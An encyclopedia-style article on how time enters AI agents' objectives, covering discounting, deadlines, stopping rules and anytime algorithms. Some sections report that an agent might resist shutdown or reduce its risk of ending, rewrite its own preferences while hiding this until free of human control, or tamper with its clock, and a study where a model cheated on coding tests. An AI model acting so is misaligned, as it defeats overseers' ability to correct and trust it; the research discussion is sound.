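# Deadlines, time preference and stopping rules in the objectives of AI agents

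## Time as part of an agent's objective

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robots and software that writes and tests code for hours. Most agents face a trade-off between the quality of a result and the time it takes. An agent that works longer may produce something better, but the person waiting for it gets it later and usually pays for the extra computation. Designers can manage this trade-off with a timer that switches the agent off. They can also write time into the objective, so that a late result counts for less than an early one, and let the agent decide when to deliver its result.

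Time in an agent's objective raises two questions that are easy to confuse and need the same vocabulary. The efficiency question is whether an agent should stop now or continue, given what it knows so far. A stopping rule is a rule for making that decision. The safety question is whether an agent has less reason to gather money, computing power or influence, or to resist shutdown, if nothing after this afternoon counts in its objective.

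### Agents, rewards and episodes

Most of that vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current state and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximises the expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all rewards up to some final step. When the interaction divides naturally into finite runs, such as games of chess or trips through a maze, each run is an episode, and the next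 one starts afresh regardless of how the last one ended.

The designer has to express every goal through the reward, including speed. One exercise in the chapter describes a robot that earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with the total over the episode as its objective. After a good deal of training, the robot shows no improvement, probably because it earns the same total whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand. The usual fix is to give a reward of −1 for every step before the robot escapes. A reward can also favor longer episodes. In another of the textbook's examples, a controller earns 1 for every step on which it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, so longer runs earn a higher total.

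### Language models as agents

The agents that now do office work and programming are built on large language models. A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a piece of text such as a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train some of these models, called reasoning models, to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The computation a model uses while it answers is called test-time compute, as distinct from the computation used to train it.

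A model on its own is not an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a model runs no continuing loop and needs at least tools to act with and a memory that carries information from one call to the next. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a search engine or a command line. The harness is the software that supplies the loop, tools and memory, and *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) list what the harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call and when execution may stop.

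Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its agent loop as one in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats until the task is complete. Most of the difficulty is in deciding when the task is complete. A report or a piece of software rarely reaches a point where it is unmistakably complete, and in the ordinary loop the model ends the run just by writing a reply that calls no more tools.

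For a model that only reasons, running time grows with the number of tokens, so a token budget (a limit on how many tokens the model may generate) works as a rough clock. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fails once the model uses tools, because the total time then also includes the time the tools take to respond. A short chain of reasoning that launches a slow program can take longer than a long chain that launches none. The paper's experiments with text adventure games suggest that tool response time matters in practice. In one game with instant responses and a time limit of one to two minutes, a model with 8 billion parameters outscored one with 32 billion because it made more moves. When each response took about 50 seconds, all the models made roughly the same number of moves and the largest one scored highest.

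A language model has no internal clock. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that a model can infer the time only from its context, for instance from timestamps or a clock that the harness lets it consult. An objective that refers to minutes therefore depends on information that the agent may not have.

### Three ways to make delay count

Let *q* be the quality of a result, *t* the time at which the agent delivers it, and *U* its value under the agent's objective. *U* can depend on *t* in three basic ways.

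A **delay cost** subtracts a fixed amount *c* for each unit of time:

U = q − ct

A **deadline** leaves the value untouched up to a time *T* and removes it afterwards:

U = q if t ≤ T, and U = 0 if t > T

**Discounting** multiplies the value by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each unit of time:

U = γ^t · q

All three forms are much older than language models. Breese and Horvitz (1990), in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, wrote the deadline as a step function of this kind. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, used the linear and exponential forms to model how delay harms a patient.

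Suppose an agent is writing a report. After 10 minutes it has a draft of quality 0.6, and after 60 minutes it would have one of quality 0.9. The table gives the value of each draft under four objectives.

| Objective | Deliver after 10 minutes | Deliver after 60 minutes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay cost of 0.01 a minute | 0.50 | 0.30 | 10 minutes |
| Discounting at 1% a minute (γ = 0.99) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 10 minutes |
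| Deadline at 60 minutes | 0.60 | 0.90 | 60 minutes |
| Deadline at 30 minutes | 0.60 | 0 | 10 minutes |

With these numbers, the delay cost and the discount factor lead to the same choice, but with others they may not. The agent switches to the longer report once the delay cost falls below 0.006 a minute, or the discount below about 0.8% a minute. If the reports are worth 6 and 9 instead of 0.6 and 0.9, a delay cost of 0.01 a minute is small by comparison and the agent waits (8.4 against 5.9). Under discounting it still delivers early, because a given delay reduces every value by the same proportion. Anyone who sets a delay cost therefore has to know roughly what the result is worth, which isn't necessary for setting a discount factor.

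A linear time penalty also grows without limit. At 0.01 a minute, a report of quality 0.9 has a net value of zero after 90 minutes and a negative value after that, so the agent would have done better not to start. Horvitz and Rutledge dealt with this by not letting the value fall below zero.

Unlike the other objectives, a deadline gives the agent no reason to finish earlier than *T*. If the report stopped improving after 40 minutes, an agent whose only time preference was a 60-minute deadline would be indifferent between delivering it immediately and waiting another 20 minutes. A deadline also makes uncertainty about running time matter a great deal. Breese and Horvitz studied a program that first spends time simplifying a problem and then solves it, without knowing exactly how long the solving will take. They showed that when all results delivered on time are worth the same, the best plan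 maximises the probability of finishing before the deadline. In the report example, quality also varies, so the agent has to multiply each version's value by its probability of being ready on time. If the longer report has only a 60% chance of being ready by minute 60, and a late report is worth nothing, its expected value is 0.54, so the 10-minute draft is the better choice.

The deadline is often uncertain. Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Reasoning*, treat this as a common case and represent it with a probability distribution over possible deadlines. The expected value of a result at time *t* is then its quality times the probability that the deadline has not yet passed, so a result of a given quality loses value gradually instead of all at once. If that probability shrinks by 1% every minute, this is equivalent to discounting with γ = 0.99 per minute.

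Horvitz and Rutledge built their time-dependent values into Protos, an experimental program that gave advice on emergency treatment. Protos computed the probability of a diagnosis in stages, and after each stage it compared the expected benefit of a more precise probability with the expected harm of waiting. To quantify that harm, the researchers used hypothetical gambles, asking an emergency physician what risk of instant death would make someone indifferent between an immediate cure and treatment at time *t*. In one case, the program had to decide whether to recommend a dangerous ventilation therapy, and it stopped computing after 20 seconds. When the researchers lowered only the harm per second, it computed for 40 seconds.

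Such functions are needed because the method that is fastest on average is not always the one people would prefer. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example. Algorithm A solves 99 of 100 problems in a second each, then runs for 10 days on the last one without solving it. Algorithm B runs for 10 days on every problem and solves none. Nearly everyone would choose A, yet A's average may be far worse, because its last run might go on for a century if nobody stopped it. In reality someone would give up long before that. The paper sets out six conditions on preferences between algorithms whose answers are equally good, including that sooner is never worse and that solving the problem in time is better than failing to. It proves that anyone who meets these conditions is in effect maximising the expected value of a function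 that never rises with time and reaches its minimum when the user gives up. The theorem does not determine the function's shape before then. A step, a straight line and a decaying curve would all qualify, provided that each reaches its minimum at that moment, so the choice among them has to depend on the facts of the case.

All of this concerns only when the agent stops, not what it does before then. A penalty on delay can even make some resources more attractive. Under the delay penalty above, a faster computer that delivered the better report in 10 minutes would raise the report's value from 0.3 to 0.8.

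### The horizon

A deadline has a sharp edge and discounting has none, so it helps to have a measure of how far ahead a discounting agent looks. Take an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. Its discounted return is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted sum with γ = 0.99 is 100, the same as the sum of 100 undiscounted rewards of 1. The agent's horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic. The term now often covers any agent that gives no weight to anything after a short horizon, such as the current episode.

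The word suggests a line beyond which nothing is visible, and for discounting that is misleading. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37% of its value. A reward of 1,000 that lies 500 steps away, five times as far as the horizon, is worth about 6.6 now, which is more than six immediate rewards of 1. A sufficiently large prize can therefore outweigh the discount, whereas no prize is large enough to count after a deadline. (Discount curves that are not exponential behave differently again.)

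The horizon is also measured in steps, and Sutton and Barto stress that a step need not be a fixed interval of real time. A discount factor that gives a horizon of 100 steps covers a few sentences if each step is one token, but more than four days if each step is a tool call that takes an hour.

### Where a limit can sit

So far the limit has been part of the objective. In deployed systems it usually sits somewhere else.

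A limit on an agent's work may be a cutoff imposed from outside. With Anthropic's *Session budgets*, for example, the platform adds up the cost of an agent's session and stops sending new requests to the model once the total reaches a set dollar amount. This works whether or not the model is told about the budget, but a model that detects a cutoff may change its behaviour. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once.

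A limit can also be part of the instructions. With Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer gives the model a number of tokens for the whole job, and the model sees a running countdown. The company describes the budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap", which the model may exceed when stopping mid-action would do more damage than finishing. A separate setting cuts off any single reply that grows too long. Even so, if the budget is plainly too small, the model may decline the task or stop early with a partial result. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko combined an instruction with a cutoff. They asked agents to work for a stated period, left them free to return early or late, and set a hidden timer at twice the longest period they requested for that task. Only 41 of roughly 2,000 runs reached the timer.

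Time can also be part of the objective itself. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference this makes in simulated robots. In one task, a one-legged robot earns reward for hopping forward, and a timer ends each episode. When the researchers made the time limit part of the task and let the agent observe the time remaining, it learned to hurl itself forward at the last moment and fall, because nothing that happened after the limit could reduce its reward. They also trained agents whose objective continued past the timer, which was only a convenience for training. When the timer ended one of these runs, the learning algorithm added an estimate of the reward that would have followed, instead of the usual zero. An agent trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

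For language models, the nearest equivalent is a training reward that depends on time. Ma and colleagues gave their model no reward for an answer that came after the time limit, and a slightly higher reward for a correct answer that used more of the available time. On competition mathematics problems with a tight limit, the resulting model finished in time on 53% of attempts, against 30% for Qwen3-8B, a standard model of the same size. Including a deadline in the training reward evidently does not yet make a model meet it reliably, since the trained model still ran over on nearly half of its attempts.

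## Discounting and consistency over time

An agent that discounts the future re-evaluates the same rewards at every step as they get closer in time. Depending on the shape of its discount curve, it may come to rank them differently even though the rewards themselves have not changed.

### Preference reversal

Discounting by the same factor γ at every step is exponential discounting. Hyperbolic discounting instead divides a reward's value by a number that grows with the delay. In the simplest version, a reward *A* that is *D* steps away is worth

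V = A/(1 + D)

Suppose an agent with this curve can have 10 now or 15 one step later. The 15 is worth only 7.5 to it, so it takes the 10. If both rewards are moved ten steps into the future, the agent plans to wait for the 15, but when step 10 arrives it takes the 10. Economists call this a preference reversal. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.8 makes the same choice at both times.

| Discounting | Time of decision | Value of 10 at step 10 | Value of 15 at step 11 | Choice |
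|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | Step 0 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 15 |
| Hyperbolic | Step 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Exponential | Step 0 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 15 |
| Exponential | Step 10 | 10 | 12 | 15 |

For the exponential discounter, the larger reward is always worth 1.2 times the smaller one, because each extra step of waiting reduces a reward's value by 20%. For the hyperbolic discounter, the extra step halves the larger reward's value when the smaller reward is available immediately, but reduces it by only about 8% when the smaller reward is ten steps away. An exponential discounter can also be impatient and still consistent, since with γ = 0.6 it would plan to take the reward of 10 and then take it.

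Many people reverse their preferences as the rewards get closer. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

### Which time preferences are consistent

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that an agent that restarts the same discount curve at every moment makes consistent plans only if the curve is exponential. Lattimore and Hutter extended this to agents whose curve changes as they age. They proved that an agent is consistent in every environment if and only if, at any later time, its weights for future dates are proportional to its original weights for those dates. The original weights can have any shape, provided that they stay tied to fixed dates.

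A fixed deadline causes no inconsistency, because an agent that counts everything up to noon and nothing afterwards still does so at eleven. A constant penalty per minute of delay doesn't cause inconsistency either, since five more minutes carry the same penalty whenever the agent considers them. But an agent that always counts only the next hour is inconsistent, because its horizon moves forward as it works.

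Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which inconsistent discounting leaves an agent with nothing. At each step, the agent can stop and collect a reward or move on, and the reward for stopping rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one moves on, intending to collect 2/3. At the next step it sees that it could get 3/4 by waiting, so it moves on again, and it never stops to collect a reward. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would move on twice and collect 3/4. The same thing could happen to an agent polishing a report if its objective covered a rolling window of time. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead without serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, cause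 only small losses.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) tested the value of consistency on 50 Atari games by comparing two hyperbolic agents that could both observe the time step. One kept a fixed discount weight for each time step, while the other restarted its discount curve at every step. The first agent, whose preferences were consistent over time, scored higher in 33 games.

### What an inconsistent agent has reason to do

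An agent that doesn't know it is inconsistent keeps making plans that it will later abandon. If it does know, its later self is in effect another agent with different preferences. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) discusses what an advanced AI in this position might do. It points out that time inconsistency need not be irrational in the economists' sense, because at each moment the agent can rank its options coherently and choose the best one.

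An agent could remove options that it expects its later self to choose wrongly. It could also give its later self less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information, so that following the old plan is safer than making a new one. Miller and Yampolskiy note that weakening its later self is dangerous for the agent, because that self may make poor decisions in situations the plan doesn't cover.

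An agent that cannot bind its later self can still plan around what that self will do. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game. In one of their examples, the first player can immediately secure an outcome worth 8 to it. A longer plan would be worth 9, but the second player would depart from it and leave the first with 5, so the first player should take the 8. Such a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, which Lattimore and Hutter consider another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

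An agent that can rewrite its own preferences has a more direct solution. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, the agent replaces the weight 1/(1 + D) with 1/(1 + D + m), where *m* is the number of steps since the rewrite. If the agent in the table had done this at step 0, then at step 10 it would value the two rewards at 0.91 and 1.25, as it had planned, and would wait for the 15.

The forum post *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* uses this to argue about which discount curves a designer can rely on. In its example, an agent gives weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.09 to rewards now, one step away and two steps away. The agent prefers 5 units in two steps to 1 unit in one step (0.45 against 0.1), but one step later it would prefer the 1 unit (1 against 0.5). The post concludes that an AI that can modify itself will remove a hyperbolic discount curve and keep an exponential one. The exponential curve is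 self-similar, meaning any later stretch of it has the same shape as the whole.

The argument gives a valid reason to change, but stability requires less than self-similarity. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that any discount curve fixed to dates is stable, including a deadline and Miller and Yampolskiy's rewritten hyperbola. Self-similarity matters only if the curve restarts at every step.

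The agent's first rewrite would not remove its impatience, because it would preserve the weights the agent had at that moment, which strongly favour the near future. But the agent would become much more patient over time. Immediately after the rewrite, a reward one step away counts for half as much as an immediate one. A thousand steps later, a reward one step away counts for 99.9% as much as an immediate one. A designer who used a hyperbolic curve to make an agent short-sighted could therefore end up with a very patient one.

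The agent may also leave its preferences as they are, or delay rewriting them. Its designers may have prevented it from changing them, or it may have an easier way to bind its later self. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might wait until it was no longer under human control, to avoid revealing that it could change its goals. An exponential discounter has no comparable reason to change itself, but a successor it builds could still have a different discount rate.

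### Discounting as a chance that the run will end

A constant risk that the run will end has the same effect as exponential discounting, and Lattimore and Hutter give this as one justification for discounting exponentially. Suppose an agent values a reward the same whenever it comes, but its run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. The probability that it is still running after *t* steps is γ^t, so a reward *r* due at that point has an expected value of γ^t · *r*, the same as its discounted value. The horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps is then the expected length of the run, which is 100 steps if the risk is 1% per step.

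An agent that discounts by 0.99 per step and runs no risk of ending values a reward of 1 at every step at 100. So does an agent that does not discount but faces a 1% risk of ending at every step. The two agents rank plans identically as long as no plan affects the risk. If the second agent finds a way to reduce its risk to 0.1%, it has a strong reason to do so, because the value of its future rises to 1,000. The first agent has no risk to reduce. We therefore cannot tell from choices made while the risk is fixed whether an agent cares less about later rewards or expects not to be there to receive them, and the difference matters if the agent can influence its own shutdown.

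A hyperbolic curve can also come from risk, as Peter Sozou showed in 1998. Suppose an agent is uncertain how high the risk is, and its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean *k*. Averaged over this distribution, the probability that it is still running after a delay *D* is 1/(1 + kD). Yet this agent does not reverse its preferences, because the longer it survives, the more evidence it has that the risk is low, and its curve flattens. For *k* = 1, its weights after *m* steps are proportional to 1/(1 + D + m), the same as those of Miller and Yampolskiy's rewritten agent. So a hyperbolic curve measured at a single moment does not prove that an agent is inconsistent.

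### Which clock the discount runs on

The effect of a faster model on the discount also depends on whether a step is a token, a tool call or a second of real time.

With γ = 0.999 per token, the horizon is 1,000 tokens. A model that writes 50 tokens a second covers that in 20 seconds, and a reward one second away keeps 95% of its value. If new hardware raises the speed to 500 tokens a second, the horizon shrinks to 2 seconds and the same reward keeps only 61%. To restore the original discount rate in real time, the designer would have to raise γ to about 0.9999. If the discount is instead applied per second, with γ = 0.99, the horizon stays at 100 seconds, but the faster model can produce 50,000 tokens within it, up from 5,000. A per-second discount meant to keep an agent from planning far ahead therefore gets looser as the agent speeds up, unless the designer adjusts it.

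Each clock also creates its own incentives. An agent that discounts by the token loses nothing by waiting for a tool, however long the tool takes. One that discounts by the tool call has a reason to pack as many commands as it can into each call. Discounting in real time avoids both problems but requires a reliable clock, and language models don't have one built in. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* notes that the agent may also be able to tamper with the clock. If rewards are worth more at an earlier reading, setting the clock back raises their value. Miller and Yampolskiy raise the more remote possibility that an agent and its fast-travelling copy could come to want different things, because under relativity, clocks that move at different speeds disagree.

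### Time preferences measured in language models

Researchers estimate a language model's discount rate by offering it choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, because developers do not write the rate into the model's preferences as a readable number.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount a model valued as much as the immediate $1,000, and they used these estimates to draw its discount curve. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's curve closely, while an exponential fitted it poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but a good hyperbolic fit does not show this, because a hyperbola can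 be steep or shallow. They left models without a consistent curve out of the main analysis. Because one option was always immediate, the experiment could not show whether a model would reverse its choice between two future rewards as they drew nearer.

*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, repeating each question 20 times. The implied annual interest rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models were fairly consistent, and giving the user different names made almost no difference. The rates look like ordinary interest rates, so the models may have been giving conventional financial advice. *EconEvals* leaves open whether the rates carry over to other contexts. If they did, they would hardly affect an agent's working pace, since 11.4% a year is about 0.001%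 an hour.

Two studies from 2026 used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard psychological test with 27 choices between money today and more money later. The answers give a discount rate *k* in the formula V = A/(1 + kD), where *V* is the present value of an amount *A* received after *D* days. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) reports rates below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At the human rate, a sum loses half its value after 77 days; at 0.005, this takes 200 days. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports median rates between 0.0003 and 0.006 for seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

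Those rates are easy to change. When Ozer and Nti told the models in a fresh conversation to imagine being under pressure, *k* rose 2.8-fold on average, although it did not change for three of the seven models. When they gave the same instruction after a first round of answers, *k* rose 12.6-fold. Ozer and Nti think the models took the repeated question as a request for different answers, which would make *k* a poor measure of any lasting trait. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) also found that prompts could shift some reasoning models towards later rewards. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not vary in an orderly way with the length of the delay and the size of the premium for waiting.

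A model that answers such questions patiently may still fail to respect a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and specified a time horizon of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger sum about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 95–100% of cases.

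There is less evidence on what models do when a choice has consequences. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 simulated episodes in which an agent could take a reward of 1 at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for 2. The agents, built on eight mostly older or smaller models, took the smaller reward in about one episode in six, sometimes in the last six steps. Neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting can explain these late choices, because waiting becomes more attractive as the remaining delay shrinks. The prompts may have contributed, since some told the agent that it was a child or that it craved the reward.

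In a related area, stated choices have also proved a poor guide to what models do. In Ozer and Nti's study, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected dishonest or harmful shortcuts in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but then cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks whose tests contradicted their specifications. That result concerns only shortcuts, and Ozer and Nti did not check whether *k* predicts anything an agent does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. They found, for example, that models avoided the longer version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. They did not measure discount rates, but a similar experiment could make a model work through the delay it had agreed to.

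## Anytime algorithms

An anytime algorithm can return an answer whenever someone interrupts it, and its answers get better the longer it runs. This helps an agent that has to decide when to stop, because it needs a usable result at that point, and many ordinary programs produce none until they finish. In making the decision, the agent has to take into account the harm from delay and how much its result would improve if it continued.

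### Where the idea came from

In the late 1980s, two groups of researchers proposed essentially the same idea. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, criticised judging algorithms only by how long they take to finish, as if an unfinished result were worthless. Horvitz's example is a system that looks after an intensive-care patient with breathing problems. Whether to give a costly treatment depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition, which the system estimates by random sampling. The estimate becomes more precise the longer the system runs, but Horvitz discounted its value for delay. The discounted value rises to a peak and then declines, so the system should stop at the peak.

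The system also has a second method, which uses a simplified model of the problem. It gives a rough estimate sooner than sampling does but improves more slowly afterwards. Sampling initially reaches the higher peak, but if the patient suddenly shows signs of poor oxygenation, delay does more harm and the second method reaches the higher peak. Urgency therefore affects both which algorithm the system should run and for how long.

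Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. They described a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time for an object and sometimes very little. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that could pause and resume with almost no overhead, return an answer whenever they stopped, and improve their answers predictably.

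### Performance profiles

A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. Dean and Boddy distinguished several shapes. An ordinary program has a one-step profile, with no value until it finishes and full value afterwards. Other profiles rise in a straight line, sometimes up to a ceiling. The most useful shape in practice has diminishing returns, so that each extra minute adds no more than the one before. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) describes a simulated robot whose route planner took roughly 30% as long as a standard search and found paths about 10% longer than the shortest one.

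Profiles also help an agent divide its time between tasks. When several objects are on the belt, Dean and Boddy's method works back from the last deadline and gives each slice of computing time to whichever object would gain most from it. Zilberstein applied the same principle to programs that work in stages, such as one that diagnoses a fault and then plans the repair. Suppose the two stages have qualities 1 − e^(−0.1t) and 1 − e^(−0.2t) after *t* minutes, and the quality of the whole is their sum. With 20 minutes available, the best division is about 11 minutes for the first stage and 9 for the second, because a little more time would then add about the same amount to either stage.

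### Calculating when to stop

Suppose an algorithm's answer has the following quality after *t* minutes, and each minute of delay costs 0.02:

q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10)

The net value is then

U(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10) − 0.02t

After t minutes, quality rises at a rate of 0.1 · e^(−t/10) a minute, quickly at first and then more slowly. The agent should continue until this rate falls to the delay penalty of 0.02 a minute. That happens when e^(−t/10) = 0.2, or t = 10 · ln 5, which is about 16.1 minutes. The answer then has a quality of 0.8.

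| Running time | Quality | Total delay cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10 minutes | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 16.1 minutes | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 30 minutes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

If there is also a deadline at 10 minutes, the agent must stop then, at a quality of 0.63, although its net value is still rising. A deadline at 20 minutes would make no difference, because the agent would already have stopped. Without the delay cost, it would use all 20 minutes. Doubling the delay cost to 0.04 brings the best stopping time forward to about 9.2 minutes, at a quality of 0.6.

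### Interruptible and contract algorithms

The calculation assumes that the agent can stop at any time. An interruptible algorithm allows this, but a contract algorithm has to receive its running time in advance and may have no result if it stops earlier. For example, a program that plans a robot's movements on a grid has to fix the grid's spacing before it starts. A finer grid gives a better plan but takes longer, and stopping halfway through the calculation on a fine grid may give no plan at all. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) note in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain, while interruptible ones are more convenient to use.

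Russell and Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to turn any contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The program runs the algorithm for 1 minute, then starts again with a contract of 2 minutes, then 4, then 8, and so on. If someone interrupts it, it returns the answer from the longest contract it has completed. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract ends, because the program has used nearly all of that contract's time but does not yet have its answer.

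| Contract in progress | Interruption just before | Longest completed contract | Time spent ÷ completed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | minute 3 | 1 minute | 3 |
| 4 minutes | minute 7 | 2 minutes | 3.5 |
| 8 minutes | minute 15 | 4 minutes | 3.75 |
| 16 minutes | minute 31 | 8 minutes | 3.875 |

The ratio approaches 4 but never reaches it, so after the first minute the program always has an answer at least as good as the one the contract algorithm would have produced in a quarter of the time.

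Doubling is the best constant growth rate. If each contract is *b* times as long as the one before, the worst-case ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4.5 for b = 1.5, 4 for b = 2 and 4.5 for b = 3. Slower growth wastes more time on contracts that later ones replace, and faster growth leaves longer gaps between answers. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999) that no sequence of contracts on a single processor can guarantee a ratio below 4. They also showed how to choose the contract lengths for a random deadline with a known probability distribution.

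The factor of four applies to time, and its effect on quality depends on the performance profile. With the profile used above, an interruption just before minute 31 yields the 8-minute answer, with a quality of 0.55, whereas a single 31-minute contract would have reached 0.95. Just before minute 127, the program has a 32-minute answer with a quality of 0.96, so a single longer contract would have added little.

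The slowdown can be well below the worst case. Zilberstein describes a fault-diagnosis system that ran about half as fast after its developer made it interruptible in this way. Extra processors also reduce the worst-case slowdown. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best possible ratio with *m* processors is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m, or about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten.

### Monitoring progress

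An agent uses a fixed allocation when it sets its running time, such as the 16.1 minutes above, before it starts. This works well if the algorithm's solution improves at much the same rate on every run. When the rate varies, as it often does, the agent can do better by checking its progress and revising its plan.

This requires a profile that accounts for the quality reached so far. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) defines a dynamic performance profile, which gives the probability of reaching each quality level after a further period of work, starting from the current level. In the example above, each minute closes about 9.5% of the gap between the current quality and 1. Suppose this holds for fast and slow runs alike. Another minute then adds more quality than the time penalty of 0.02 as long as the quality is below 0.79, however long the run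 has taken. A run that reaches 0.8 after 9 minutes should therefore stop, while one that has reached only 0.7 after 16 minutes should continue for about 4 more.

This rule compares stopping now with stopping after one more step. Hansen and Zilberstein proved that the comparison gives the best decision if three conditions hold: the expected gain from another step never rises as quality improves, the utility lost to the delay of another step never falls as time passes, and the comparison takes negligible time.

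The one-step comparison can fail if improvement stalls before a large gain. Suppose an answer has a quality of 0.40 and each further minute of delay subtracts 0.05 from its value. The next minute would raise the quality only to 0.41, but every minute after that would have a 50% chance of raising it to the maximum of 0.80. An agent using the one-step comparison would stop, because the next minute adds 0.01 in quality and subtracts 0.05 for delay. Yet after two minutes the expected quality is 0.605 and the delay penalty is 0.10, for a net value of 0.505, which is better than stopping at 0.40.

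Hansen and Zilberstein avoid this mistake with dynamic programming, a method that solves a sequence of decisions by starting with the last one and working backwards. The value *V* of being at quality *q* at time *t* is the larger of two numbers, the value of stopping immediately and the expected value of continuing for one more step:

V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) · V(q′, t + Δt) }

Here *q′* is a possible quality after the next step, Δt is the length of the step, and the sum is over all possible values of *q′*. At the maximum running time the agent has to stop, so *V* equals *U*. The program calculates *V* backward from there, one step at a time, to the start. It does this in advance and stores the results in a table, so during the run the agent only has to look up whether to stop.

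Checking progress can take time, and Hansen and Zilberstein's method also decides how often to check. Suppose the agent in the last example can run for up to three more minutes. Checking after the first minute is pointless, because the agent should continue in any case. After the second minute, there is a 50% chance that the answer has already reached 0.80. If a check shows that it has, the agent can stop and avoid the 0.05 penalty for the third minute. The check therefore saves 0.025 on average. If the penalty for checking is larger than that, the agent should run for all three minutes without checking.

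### Predicting progress from the current run

Building the profile in advance often means running the algorithm to completion on more than a thousand sample problems, which can take hours or even weeks. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) describes a program that doesn't need a prepared profile. About ten times a second, the program fits a curve to the solution quality it has observed so far in the current run and extends the curve into the future. It lets the algorithm continue as long as some later point on the curve has a higher net value than stopping now.

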